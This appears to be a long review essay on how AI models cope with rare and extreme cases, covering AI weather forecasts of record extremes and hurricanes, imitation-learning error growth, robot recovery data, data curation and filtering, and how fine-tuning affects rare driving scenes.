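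One practical response is to combine AI and physics-based models, using each for what it does well. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes an attempt to do this for the July 2023 floods in North China. Researchers used an AI model to forecast the large-scale weather around the region and a physics-based model to forecast the rain within it. This gave useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based model also produced the large-scale forecast.

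### Record heat, cold and wind

Experiments on one kind of storm, and especially a case study of one flood, might not be typical. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined far more events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Sebastian Engelke's argument for keeping physics-based models comes from this study.

They divided the world's land into about 244,000 cells, and for each cell and calendar month found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of separate events was much smaller. They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based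 forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

Across all weather, the three AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly all forecast lengths, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lengths. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The results for 2018 were similar.

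The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records of every kind. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, while the error of HRES stayed nearly constant for cold records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a "structural extrapolation problem" and behave as if there were a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

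Several studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion, and their main objection is strong. The three AI models each produce a single forecast, and their training minimizes average error. When several outcomes are possible, a forecast near their average best achieves this.

Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, in a town where the record is 41°C. The best single forecast by this standard is 40°C, which is 2 degrees too low if the high is 42°C and 4 degrees too low if it is 44°C. If we look only at the days that broke the record, the forecasts are always too low, and the error grows with the margin. The study of records found the same pattern, which arises here even though the forecaster made no mistake.

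HRES calculates one possible future instead of an average. That future will sometimes be 44°C, so HRES catches more of the records but also raises more false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which compared three AI models with HRES on records from 2022. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. HRES tended to score better when the researchers counted only the days on which a record occurred, and the AI models generally scored better when false alarms counted too. Zhongwei Zhang, one of the co-authors, also led the earlier study.

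The earlier study anticipated part of this. It warned against relying on errors from record days alone, and HRES still did better in its tests that count false alarms. It also predicted that newer, probabilistic AI models would probably have the same trouble with records, since they learn from the same data. These models produce a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble, so they don't need to average.

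That prediction has not held up well. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. On the record cases, the average of each AI ensemble was typically off by 1.4 to 2.9°C, compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for the physics-based one. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based forecasts matched the AI ones on both measures, but not on scores that also account for false alarms.

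Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on records from the same year. The AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold at almost every forecast length. As the records became more extreme, their lead grew for heat but shrank for wind.

Both studies cover only one year, and they seem to disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast too many of the most extreme ones. This may be because they checked the forecasts against different estimates of the actual weather, a choice that can reverse the ranking of models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), from the same month, still calls weaker performance on unprecedented extremes a fundamental limitation of AI weather models.

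On balance, the study of records now looks like poor evidence for a ceiling on AI forecasts. But the newer results do not show that AI models can extrapolate in the sense that the hurricane experiment tested. A temperature that would set a July record in Scotland could be ordinary in Spain, which the training data includes. A model could therefore forecast local records very well only by applying what it learned from one region to another.

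The result of the hurricane experiment also holds despite the objection about averages. FourCastNet gives single forecasts too, and Sun and colleagues tested it on storms they already knew had become extreme, so all of their models should have made the storms somewhat too weak, and they did. But the models trained on data with random gaps still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, even though they had the same design, amount of data and test storms as the models trained without strong hurricanes. The large difference between them must therefore come from the missing hurricanes. It is still unknown whether a probabilistic model trained on the same reduced data would give at least some probability to a Category 5 storm.

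### Newer models on the storms of 2025

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) may seem to answer whether a model can extrapolate to extreme weather. The researchers tested FGN, the model behind Google's WeatherNext 2 forecasts, on tropical cyclones from 2025. Each ensemble had 49 forecasts. The researchers turned the storm positions in these forecasts into a probability map and scored each model by the probability it gave to the storm's actual location. FGN beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms. An updated version of GenCast, another AI model, beat the ECMWF ensemble on 78%.

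The AI models did less well on storm strength. Both tended to underestimate peak winds, whereas the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The AI models did get the relationship between wind and pressure about right, since the storms they forecast to have the lowest pressure also had the strongest winds.

The weak winds may have more to do with flawed data than with missing data. ERA5 underestimates winds in tropical cyclones. Developers trained both AI models first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational data, which has stronger winds, but the models still forecast storms close in strength to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the ERA5 training still influences the models, though they note that the resemblance doesn't prove this. If they are right, the wrong wind speeds fall within the normal range of the data, so a filter for outliers would miss them.

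None of this tests what happens when strong storms are absent from training, because FGN's training data covers decades of tropical cyclones, including many very strong ones. For the test, the researchers selected storms that reached hurricane strength (Category 1 or above), so not all of them were extreme. They had to leave out 12 of the 53 storms because too few forecasts contained a recognisable version of the storm.

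Accurately predicting a hurricane's location also doesn't show whether a model can extrapolate to new strengths. Large-scale winds steer hurricanes, and those winds are not rare. Even the FourCastNet models trained without strong hurricanes predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the others did, but they got the storms' strength badly wrong.

### How far this carries to systems that must act

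Some of these findings are more relevant than others to driverless cars and aircraft autopilots, which must respond to an emergency, whereas a weather model only has to describe one.

A large gap in the training data can leave the usual scores almost unchanged. This finding seems the most likely to carry over to other fields, because it depends on how averages work and not on anything specific to the atmosphere.

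The success of translocation should partly carry over to other fields, so real examples may not have to come from the place where the system will operate. Recordings of cars skidding in Oslo might help a car in Denver. But training on mid-latitude storms did not help with hurricanes, which shows that examples can match on the obvious measurement and still be useless. An aircraft can lose height quickly because the pilot chose to descend or because a wing has stalled, and records of deliberate descents may teach a model very little about stalls. The hurricane result is also mild evidence against Broaden, at least in its simplest form, since variety helped only when it included the right kind of event. The evidence is mild because FourCastNet was trained only on weather, and supporters of Broaden have much more general knowledge in mind.

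The failure to extrapolate is harder to apply to driving. A Category 5 hurricane differs from a Category 2 hurricane mostly in strength, but many road emergencies differ from normal driving in kind, as a stop sign held by a construction worker differs from a fixed one. The hurricane experiment didn't test differences in kind. They might be even harder for a model, though the Dubai forecast shows that a model can sometimes handle a locally new combination of wind and humidity.

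Forecasters also have advantages that a car lacks. A forecast has no effect on the storm, so if it is wrong, the forecaster can start again a few hours later from fresh observations. A car that responds badly to a skid makes its situation worse and may not get another attempt. Forecasters can also compare an AI model with a physics-based one, and they often have days to do it. Engineers can similarly check a model of an aircraft's motion against known equations, but no equations describe what a frightened pedestrian will do in the next two seconds.

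A closer test for driving would copy the design of the hurricane experiment. Researchers could remove every recording of a rare event, such as emergency braking above a certain force, remove the same amount of ordinary driving from a control set, and train several models on each dataset. They would then need to test the models in a simulator where braking too late causes a crash.

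## What cleaning and selecting data does to rare cases

In the hurricane experiment, researchers removed every strong storm from the training data, but ordinary cleaning usually leaves a few examples of a rare event among millions of routine records. Curation, the choice of which data to keep, remove or repeat before training, can make it easier or much harder for a model to learn from those few examples.

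### Why a few examples teach so little

During training, each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the parameters move by the average of all the pushes. Suppose that an emergency turns up in any given example with probability *p*, that each emergency gives the same useful push, and that routine examples give no push at all. Then *n* examples should contain about *np* emergencies. By chance, the actual number will typically be off by about √(*np*), so the relative error in the average push is roughly

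√(*np*) ÷ *np* = 1/√(*np*)

If the emergency occurs once in a million examples, ten million examples should contain ten of them, and the error is about 32%. A billion should contain 1,000, and the error is about 3%, so it takes a hundred times as much data to make the error ten times smaller. Five emergencies in a million flights would leave an error of about 45%.

Real routine examples do push the parameters, in many directions. Even if those pushes cancel out on average, they won't cancel exactly in any particular sample, and the remainder can be much larger than the push from the emergencies. In the theorem at the mathematical core of their "curse of rarity", Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the average push, one from all *n* examples and one in which the routine examples count as zero. Under two assumptions, the variance of the first is at least 10^*r* times that of the second, where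 *r* = −log₁₀ *p*. For a one-in-a-million event, *r* is 6, so the variance is at least a million times larger and the typical error at least a thousand times larger. With ten million examples, the 32% error becomes about 32,000%, and even with a billion, the noise would be about 30 times as large as the signal.

The first assumption is that the pushes from routine examples cancel out on average. The second is that they are typically as large as the pushes from emergencies, which Liu and Feng think is roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. But at that stage a driving model can't stay in lane either, so routine examples consistently teach it something and their pushes don't cancel out. Once it drives well, the routine pushes should mostly cancel out, but they should also be smaller. The factor of a million therefore probably overstates the problem for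 ordinary training. Liu and Feng say neither assumption has to hold exactly, and it is hard to dispute that routine data adds noise.

So rarity causes two problems. There are too few examples of emergencies, and the routine examples outweigh them. Training only on rare events, part of the first of Liu and Feng's three remedies, solves the second problem. In the example, it would bring the error back down to 32%, and reducing it further would require more examples of emergencies.

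Even then, an engineer has to choose which events to train on. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough. The model also needs near misses, so that it can learn what prevented a crash. Much of a crash recording may also be useless because it shows the time before anything dangerous happens.

Their second remedy, better generalisation and reasoning, would let a model learn from fewer examples. The third would make dangerous events less frequent, for instance through sensors built into the road or formal rules that block unsafe manoeuvres. That could save lives, but it wouldn't teach the model anything about the emergencies that still happen.

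### What flawless demonstrations leave out

Keeping only successful performances removes almost all examples of one kind of rare case, recovery from the system's own mistakes. That is why errors compound in a driving system trained by imitation.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and in situations the expert would meet, the system makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the system's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²*ε*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation. The first mistake is about equally likely at any step. If the system is lost from then on, it fails on all the remaining steps, which on average is half the task. The expected loss is about *T* × *ε* × *T*/2.

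For example, a controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps in a minute. If *ε* is one in 10,000 and the controller recovers at once from each mistake, it averages 0.06 steps in error per minute. If it never recovers, it averages about 18 steps in error over one minute and about 70 over two. Its accuracy on the expert's own recordings would be 99.99% in either case.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as steering and thrust do, the errors of simple policies can grow exponentially, even in systems that look harmless. It also proves that plain copying avoids this problem if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough. Filters that keep only the smoothest performances are therefore a concern, because they reduce that spread.

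Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a method for collecting corrections from an expert, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner encountered, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. After enough rounds, the extra loss grows roughly as *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

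If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the total error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But *u* can be as large as *T* when the mistake is beyond repair, and the advantage then disappears. A driving instructor can easily show a learner how to steer back into lane, but even an excellent pilot may be unable to demonstrate recovery from a stall just above the runway. Corrections are therefore likely to be most useful for the small errors that come before an emergency.

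### Teaching robots to recover

Robot datasets contain few recoveries. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes. They then built a training method around recoveries, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The person moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes that part of the task, and the episode ends.

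The researchers tried this on hanging up a shirt, sealing a container, packing a takeaway box and a simulated assembly task. With 5 hours of data, their robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 attempts. An earlier system had reached 75% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations, but it used a different model, so the comparison shows only roughly how much data the method saves. When the researchers ran their own comparison on the same task, adding recoveries and corrections was at least twice as efficient as adding more full demonstrations. It also worked better than adding corrections alone, in which the person continues the task from where the robot went wrong.

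An ordinary quality filter could easily discard these recoveries, because moving backwards wastes time and undoes progress. Hu and colleagues kept them, but when an attempt needed help, they trained on the person's actions and left out the robot's, so the robot learned to recover without learning to repeat its mistakes. The method in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) builds corrections for situations that demonstrations cover poorly, and similarly separates the paths it stores from the actions the robot imitates.

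Researchers disagree about whether people can stage useful failures. Hu and colleagues doubt it because contrived failures may not match the mistakes a particular robot makes. *EgoRecovery* (2026) gives some evidence that they can. People staged failures and recovered from them by hand while cameras recorded their point of view. This produced more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as operating a robot remotely. Real robots recovered better when trained on both this data and robot recoveries than on robot recoveries alone. The method uses a learned gate to control when the human data influences the robot, and it worked better with the gate than without it.

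These results are about everyday failures, and part of the benefit comes from trying again. If each attempt at a step succeeds half the time, four independent attempts will all fail only one time in 16. A robot can try again to pick up a shirt, but a car about to hit someone may have time for only one attempt.

### Five demonstrations instead of forty

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, tested how a robot performs when it has only a few examples of a task. They made two training sets from ten simulated tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. One set had 38 to 47 demonstrations of every task. The other kept all 46 demonstrations of the most common task and progressively fewer of the rest, down to five. They trained the same model on each set and divided every attempt at the seven rarest tasks into two stages, approaching the object and carrying out the task.

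Scarce data made the robot about 4.0 times as likely to fail while approaching the object, and about 1.6 times as likely to fail while doing the task after a successful approach. Zhu and colleagues conclude that scarcity mainly damages spatial reasoning, the ability to work out where the arm is relative to the object.

However, the ratios exaggerate the difference between the two phases. Averaged over the seven tasks, the reported figures imply that approach failures rose from about 13% to 44% and execution failures from about 51% to 81%, an increase of roughly 30 percentage points in each phase. The ratio is larger for approaching because the robot failed at it less often with full data. On one task, the robot already failed at execution 88% of the time with full data, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.14.

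The remedy they tried provides better evidence for their diagnosis. They generated extra examples of the approach alone by putting the rarer objects into movements from common tasks. Success across all ten simulated tasks rose from 26.5% to 36.1%, and success on six other tasks with a real robot rose from 39.1% to 54.1%. So the approach was at least a large part of the problem.

Showing the model the scarce demonstrations more often hardly helped. Overall success was 25.1%, 25.1% and 27.1% at three strengths of rebalancing, compared with 26.5% without it. This is consistent with the calculation of noise, since repeating five demonstrations raises their share of the training data but adds no new ones.

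The most common task also got worse, falling from 79% success to 57%, although it lost none of its own demonstrations. Presumably the robot had been learning something useful for it from the other nine tasks. If so, removing rare cases can also hurt performance on common ones.

### Selecting data so that rare cases stand out

Selection can also favour rare cases. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo trained a model to estimate, from the detector's learned features, how common each detected object was. People then labelled the rarest objects, and software labelled the rest.

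The researchers distinguished rare objects from hard ones. A distant car that is almost hidden behind a lorry may be hard to detect however many similar examples a model has seen. An oddly shaped vehicle in plain view may be hard to detect only because the model has seen so few like it, so more data should help. One version of their method therefore ignored objects that were more than 50 metres away or had few laser readings.

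When people labelled about 3% of the remaining data, chosen for its rareness, the detector scored 0.57 on large vehicles, which were rare in the data. The conventional method scored 0.44, and a detector trained on data labelled entirely by people scored 0.60. An engineer cleaning the data could have used the same rareness estimates to delete those vehicles as outliers.

The strongest evidence for selection comes from medicine. In *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a pool of about 35,000 abdominal CT scans with radiologists' reports, from two institutions, and a high-quality reference set of about 5,000 scans. They ranked the pool twice, once by how closely each scan's images resembled something in the reference set and once by how closely its report did. They then combined the two rankings and kept the top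 4,500 scans.

A model trained on those 4,500 scans scored 0.742 for recognising 30 medical findings, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A model trained on all 15,000 or so training scans from the first institution scored 0.741. In three versions of the selection, 22 or 23 of the 30 findings, including many of the rarest, were more common than in that institution's training data. The method seems to have worked largely by leaving out scans in which nothing was wrong.

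The model trained on everything from the first institution tended to recognise common findings best, with a correlation of 0.35 between frequency and performance. After selection, the correlation was −0.16. Patsatzi and colleagues rightly describe this comparison as descriptive, because with only 30 findings even a correlation of 0.35 could easily be due to chance. The change also does not mean that the model became better at recognising rare findings, since its scores for most findings stayed within the margin of error of the original model's. Maintaining performance on rare findings with 70% less data is still impressive, and it is good evidence that selection need not harm them.

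Four other common selection methods, tried on the same pool, all did worse than choosing scans at random. One of them picks scans as different as possible from those already chosen, and another removes near-duplicates. Selecting for variety alone may bring in many scans that are unusual only because they are of poor quality.

The researchers also tried balancing the reference set so that it represented findings more equally. Performance on the ten rarest findings then fell by roughly 8% to 10% at the first institution. But balancing also cut the set from 5,023 scans to 1,326 or fewer, so it is unclear whether the new balance or the smaller size caused the drop.

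The study provides little evidence about extreme rarity. Its least common finding appeared 16 times in the reference set, about once in 300 scans, which is roughly 3,000 times as often as a one-in-a-million event. If a condition is missing from the reference set, nothing in this method favors selecting it, and the method may well leave it out because it resembles nothing in the set.

### Filtering text for quality and harm

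Developers of language models have run much larger experiments on removing data that looks bad. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five standard filters to a random sample of web text, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models that were large enough and trained for long enough did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered sets. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

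This suggests that a model with enough capacity can largely ignore rubbish and still learn from the useful material mixed in with it. But the researchers measured average performance on fairly clean text, which doesn't test rare cases. They also estimate that training on a full web archive would take about 10³⁰ calculations to beat training on data from one of the filters, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. A model that has to run on a car's own computer may be too small to benefit.

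Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false answers. They expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if its training data repeats the claim often enough. The false rainfall totals that misled GraphCast were errors of this kind. A strange but correctly labelled input is much less likely to do harm.

Strict filters also reduce variety. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filtering is useful mainly for removing bad data at scale, and that a tiny "golden" subset is generally poor training data because it lacks diversity.

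Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing unpleasant material from training data in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained a series of language models on the same clean text plus different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. Models trained on more of these posts were better at detecting toxic text. They also wrote more of it, but this was easier to suppress afterwards, and the corrected models ended up less toxic than a corrected model trained only on clean text.

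A toy experiment in the same paper suggests why. The researchers trained a tiny model to represent 12 patterns in only four dimensions, which forced the patterns to overlap. The pattern with the fewest examples overlapped most with the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. Rare events may have the same problem if a model represents them mostly with features that belong to common events.

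Failures are a little like toxic text, in that a safety-critical system should recognise them but not reproduce them. The 4chan experiment suggests that adding failures to the training data is risky unless they are marked as failures or the model is corrected afterwards. Hu and colleagues avoided that problem by training only on the recovery.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats from training data can produce models that lack this knowledge and are hard to teach it later. Filtering out toxic text does not prevent toxicity in the same lasting way. The researchers speculate that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. The correct response to an engine fire is precise knowledge, so by this reasoning a filter that accidentally removed every example of it could leave a gap that is hard to repair.

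A filter can also remove data its designers never meant to target. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web pages that mentioned people. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men. A filter that selected for general quality reversed the pattern, removing 33.1% of the sentences about women and 44.6% of those about men. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the filters' purposes alone, and nobody could predict from its purpose alone what else a filter for faulty flight records would remove.

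### Deleting strange records or checking them

Curation tends to remove rare cases when software deletes records far from the average, or when developers keep only successes or a small set of ideal examples. It tends to make rare cases more prominent when developers thin out near-identical routine records or send strange records to a person who can tell an emergency from a fault. Correcting wrong labels should help with both common and rare cases, but repeating the same few examples probably does little.

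Suppose the engineer has analysts spend ten minutes on each of the strangest 1,000 of her million flights instead of deleting them. This would take about 167 hours. If all five emergencies were among those flights, they would make up five in a thousand of the flights reviewed, rather than five in a million, and routine flights would be much less likely to obscure them. There would still be only five emergencies, so the 45% error would remain.

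She could also test any automatic filter on a milder event that is easy to count, such as a go-around. If the filter removed 0.1% of flights at random, it would remove about 3 of the roughly 3,050 go-arounds. If it removes 300, it is disproportionately removing real but unusual flights, and probably an even larger share of the emergencies.

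## Whether training outside the domain helps with rare cases inside it

Careful curation can keep all five emergencies in the engineer's data, but it can't add new ones. Supporters of Broaden hope to make up for the shortage with data from outside aviation, which could help in several ways.

A model can learn much of what it needs in an emergency from other situations. A vision model that has learned about edges, distance and movement from millions of ordinary photographs can use its few emergency examples to learn what is unusual about emergencies. Outside data can also include things that the field's own records lack, such as sofas, which are common in web images but may never appear in a driving log.

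Written accounts may be especially valuable because emergencies make up a far larger share of text about flying than of flight recordings. Uneventful flights produce almost no writing, while a crash produces news reports, an investigation and years of discussion. But most of that text contains no sensor readings, so a model that can explain a stall well may still fail to recognise one from airspeed and pitch.

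Broad data also has a long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how common material overwhelms rare facts during training, much as routine flights overwhelm emergencies. It cites a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in patient cases, even though the prompts included the relevant signs. A model trained on broad data may know a lot about everyday objects but very little about a particular hydraulic valve.

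Developers usually adapt a general model by training it further on data from the field, a step called fine-tuning. This can weaken what the model learned before, because fine-tuning changes the parameters that hold the general knowledge, while the loss normally measures errors only on examples from the field. If a change makes a driving model slightly better at staying in lane and much worse at recognising sofas, the loss falls and training keeps the change.

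### Speech: one clean corpus against the web

The best-known evidence for training on broad data comes from speech recognition. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio and whatever transcripts came with it. They compared Whisper with models trained on LibriSpeech, which has about 960 hours of clean recordings of people reading aloud.

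One of those models got 2.7% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, the same as Whisper. On 13 other sets of recordings, which included phone calls and meetings, it averaged 29.3% and Whisper averaged 12.8%. Testing only on the clean recordings would not have revealed this difference.

Whisper's developers removed bad transcripts from their training data, including many generated by other speech recognisers, but kept the varied audio. In their view, varied audio makes a model more robust, unlike varied transcript quality.

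Whisper was also trained on about 700 times as many hours of transcribed speech, and the version in this comparison was a large model. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Whisper, with only 39 million parameters, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other recordings. The amount of data is harder to rule out. A medium-sized Whisper trained on a sample of 3,405 hours got 30.5% of English words wrong, compared with 14.4% after 13,621 hours and 9.9% with the full data. The small sample still came from all over the internet, yet the model trained on it did about as badly as the LibriSpeech model. The test sets and models differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that broad training data helps only when there is a fair amount of it.

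Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) came much closer to isolating the effect of breadth in *OLMoASR*. They trained the same model design separately on web audio and on a mixture of academic speech collections. With 113,000 hours of each, the model trained on web audio made fewer errors, and its advantage was larger on long recordings. It also did better on two test sets that did not overlap with the academic data. After more training, the gap on short recordings shrank to 0.2 percentage points, although the academic mixture included training material from some of the test collections, which gave the model trained on it an advantage on those tests. The academic mixture was itself fairly varied, so the experiment compares broad data with broader data, and one would expect a modest gain.

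Their other results suggest that adding data helps less once there is already plenty. Going from 50,000 hours to a million lowered the error rate by 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. Removing transcripts with repeated lines, a common sign of machine transcription, helped far more. It cut the error rate from 37.2% to 22.7%, even though it discarded 40% of the data.

Another filter compares each transcript with a machine-generated one and drops the recording if the two differ too much. It reduced the error rate to 20.7%, but it could be dangerous for rare cases. The two will also differ when the original transcript is correct but the speaker has an accent the machine can't transcribe accurately.

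Altering existing recordings can also add variety. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation*, used only the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and altered the pitch, loudness and vowels. The error rate fell from 56.6% to 44.9% on accented English and from 77.3% to 63.1% on schoolchildren's speech. A Whisper model of the same design had error rates of 22.0% and 31.7%, so the alterations closed only about a third of the gap with Whisper.

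The kind of variety mattered a great deal. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on sentences from a huge collection of conversations, all read by one synthetic voice. The model transcribed that voice almost perfectly, but its error rate on real speech was above 100%, which is possible because invented words count as errors. Training with 54 synthetic voices and varied speed and pitch lowered the error rate on LibriSpeech to between 70% and 80%. The wide range of subjects in the conversations did not prepare the model for unfamiliar sounds, much as training on storms at middle latitudes did not prepare FourCastNet for hurricanes.

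### Medicine and email: mixed results

Zhang and colleagues asked models to outline polyps, breast tumours and retinal blood vessels in medical images. They compared Google's Gemini, a generalist given no extra training, with a specialist model for each task. The scores below measure how much a model's outline overlaps with an expert's, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Task | Specialist's best 5% of images: specialist / Gemini | Specialist's worst 5% of images: specialist / Gemini |
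|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 97.4% / 87.7% | 4.3% / 23.6% |
| Breast tumours | 95.2% / 70.5% | 3.1% / 21.1% |
| Retinal vessels | 91.5% / 62.4% | 58.7% / 28.3% |

Gemini seems to do better than the specialist model on difficult polyps and tumours, but the "difficult" images were those on which the specialist had scored worst, and almost any other model would look good by comparison on them. To know whether Gemini is better at hard cases, we would also need the specialist's scores on Gemini's worst images. An overlap of 21% to 24% would be little use to a doctor anyway. The retinal result is more convincing, because the specialist did better even on the images it had scored worst on.

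Studies of medical language models can make a fairer comparison, between a general model and a medical version of the same size. Keng and Sun (2026) did this in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The general version chose the right definition of a medical term 76.1% of the time and the medical version 74.1%, a difference that could be chance. Neither was good at judging whether a term was jargon in its context. The general version scored 58.8% and the medical version 53.1%, when guessing would have scored 50%.

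The medical version was also overconfident. In 367 of the 368 cases that it got wrong and the general model got right, it had labeled an ordinary term as jargon. A model fine-tuned on aviation incident reports might similarly label routine events as incidents.

The medical version still had its medical knowledge. Much the same internal components handled jargon in both versions, but fine-tuning had given more influence to a few that pushed the model towards the answer "jargon". When Keng and Sun reduced the influence of those components, the medical version matched the other version. At least some of the damage from narrow training may therefore be repairable without retraining the whole model.

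In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested seven general and nine medical models on 200 medical questions and 1,761 rewordings, which a clinician had checked for changes in meaning. They paired models of the same family and similar size and counted how often a rewording changed the answer. Most differences between the pairs were not statistically significant, and specialisation predicted neither more stability nor less, so it would be wrong to conclude that it usually hurts.

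A biomedical version of the Qwen 3 model got 72% of the harder question set right, compared with 56% for the general version. But for both models, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on about a third of those questions. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model more medicine without making it any better at handling an unfamiliar description of the same patient.

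Phishing emails gave the most erratic results. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three models either on emails from one company, Enron, or on a mixture of three collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mixture seemed to raise Gemma 2's score from 0.60 to 0.91 and lower Llama 3.1's from 0.78 to 0.66. A Mistral model scored 0.81 with the Enron emails and 0.84 with the mixture.

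Those scores come from different tests, Enron emails for the Enron models and the mixture for the others, so a change could mean a better model or an easier test. The labels are also unreliable. One email marked as legitimate opens like a Nigerian prince scam. When the researchers used their best Gemma model to look for more errors, its confident predictions contradicted 18% of all the labels. That is hard to reconcile with its 91% accuracy on the test, unless the test emails were a very different mix. The study shows that the same data can affect different models differently, but its numbers are weak evidence about the effect of broader training data.

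### Rare scenes on the road

None of these studies involves an emergency, but Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) come much closer in *CoLT-Drive*. They edited rare objects into images of 29 driving scenes while keeping the road, the car's recent motion and the route the same. The 50 types of object ranged from living things and fallen trees to harmless distractions, and the set had 3,536 images. For each image, a model had to choose a speed action, such as slowing down, and a steering action, such as keeping to the lane. Three reviewers worked out which combinations were acceptable.

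The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general model that handles images and text, on about 200,000 samples of recorded driving. Its accuracy on ordinary driving rose from 12.4% to 58.3%, but its accuracy on artificial images of rare objects fell from 50.3% to 32.4%. The use of artificial images probably doesn't explain the drop, because on 75 real photographs of unusual scenes the general model scored 49.3% and the fine-tuned one 30.7%.

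This is the best evidence here that narrowing can harm performance on rare cases. Fine-tuning did not change the model's size and added to the data it had seen, so neither size nor a shortage of data can explain the drop in performance.

It is less clear that the model forgot what the objects were. In the images that kept the surrounding traffic, its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 10.9% on road hazards and from 38.3% to 16.9% on completely blocked roads, but only from 91.0% to 88.3% on harmless objects. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to carry on as normal, which is the right response to a harmless object such as a plastic bag. If so, it might still have been able to name a hazard such as a fallen tree.

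Tang and colleagues found a cheap way to recover all of the lost accuracy on rare objects. They combined the parameters of the general model, θ₀, with those of the fine-tuned one, θ₁, using the formula

θ = [sin((1 − *α*)Ω)/sin Ω] θ₀ + [sin(*α*Ω)/sin Ω] θ₁

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of parameters, treated as vectors, and *α* sets how far to move from the general model towards the fine-tuned one. When the angle is small, the result is almost an ordinary weighted average. The merged model scored 55.9% on ordinary driving, a loss of 2.4 points, and 53.0% on rare objects, a gain of 20.6 points.

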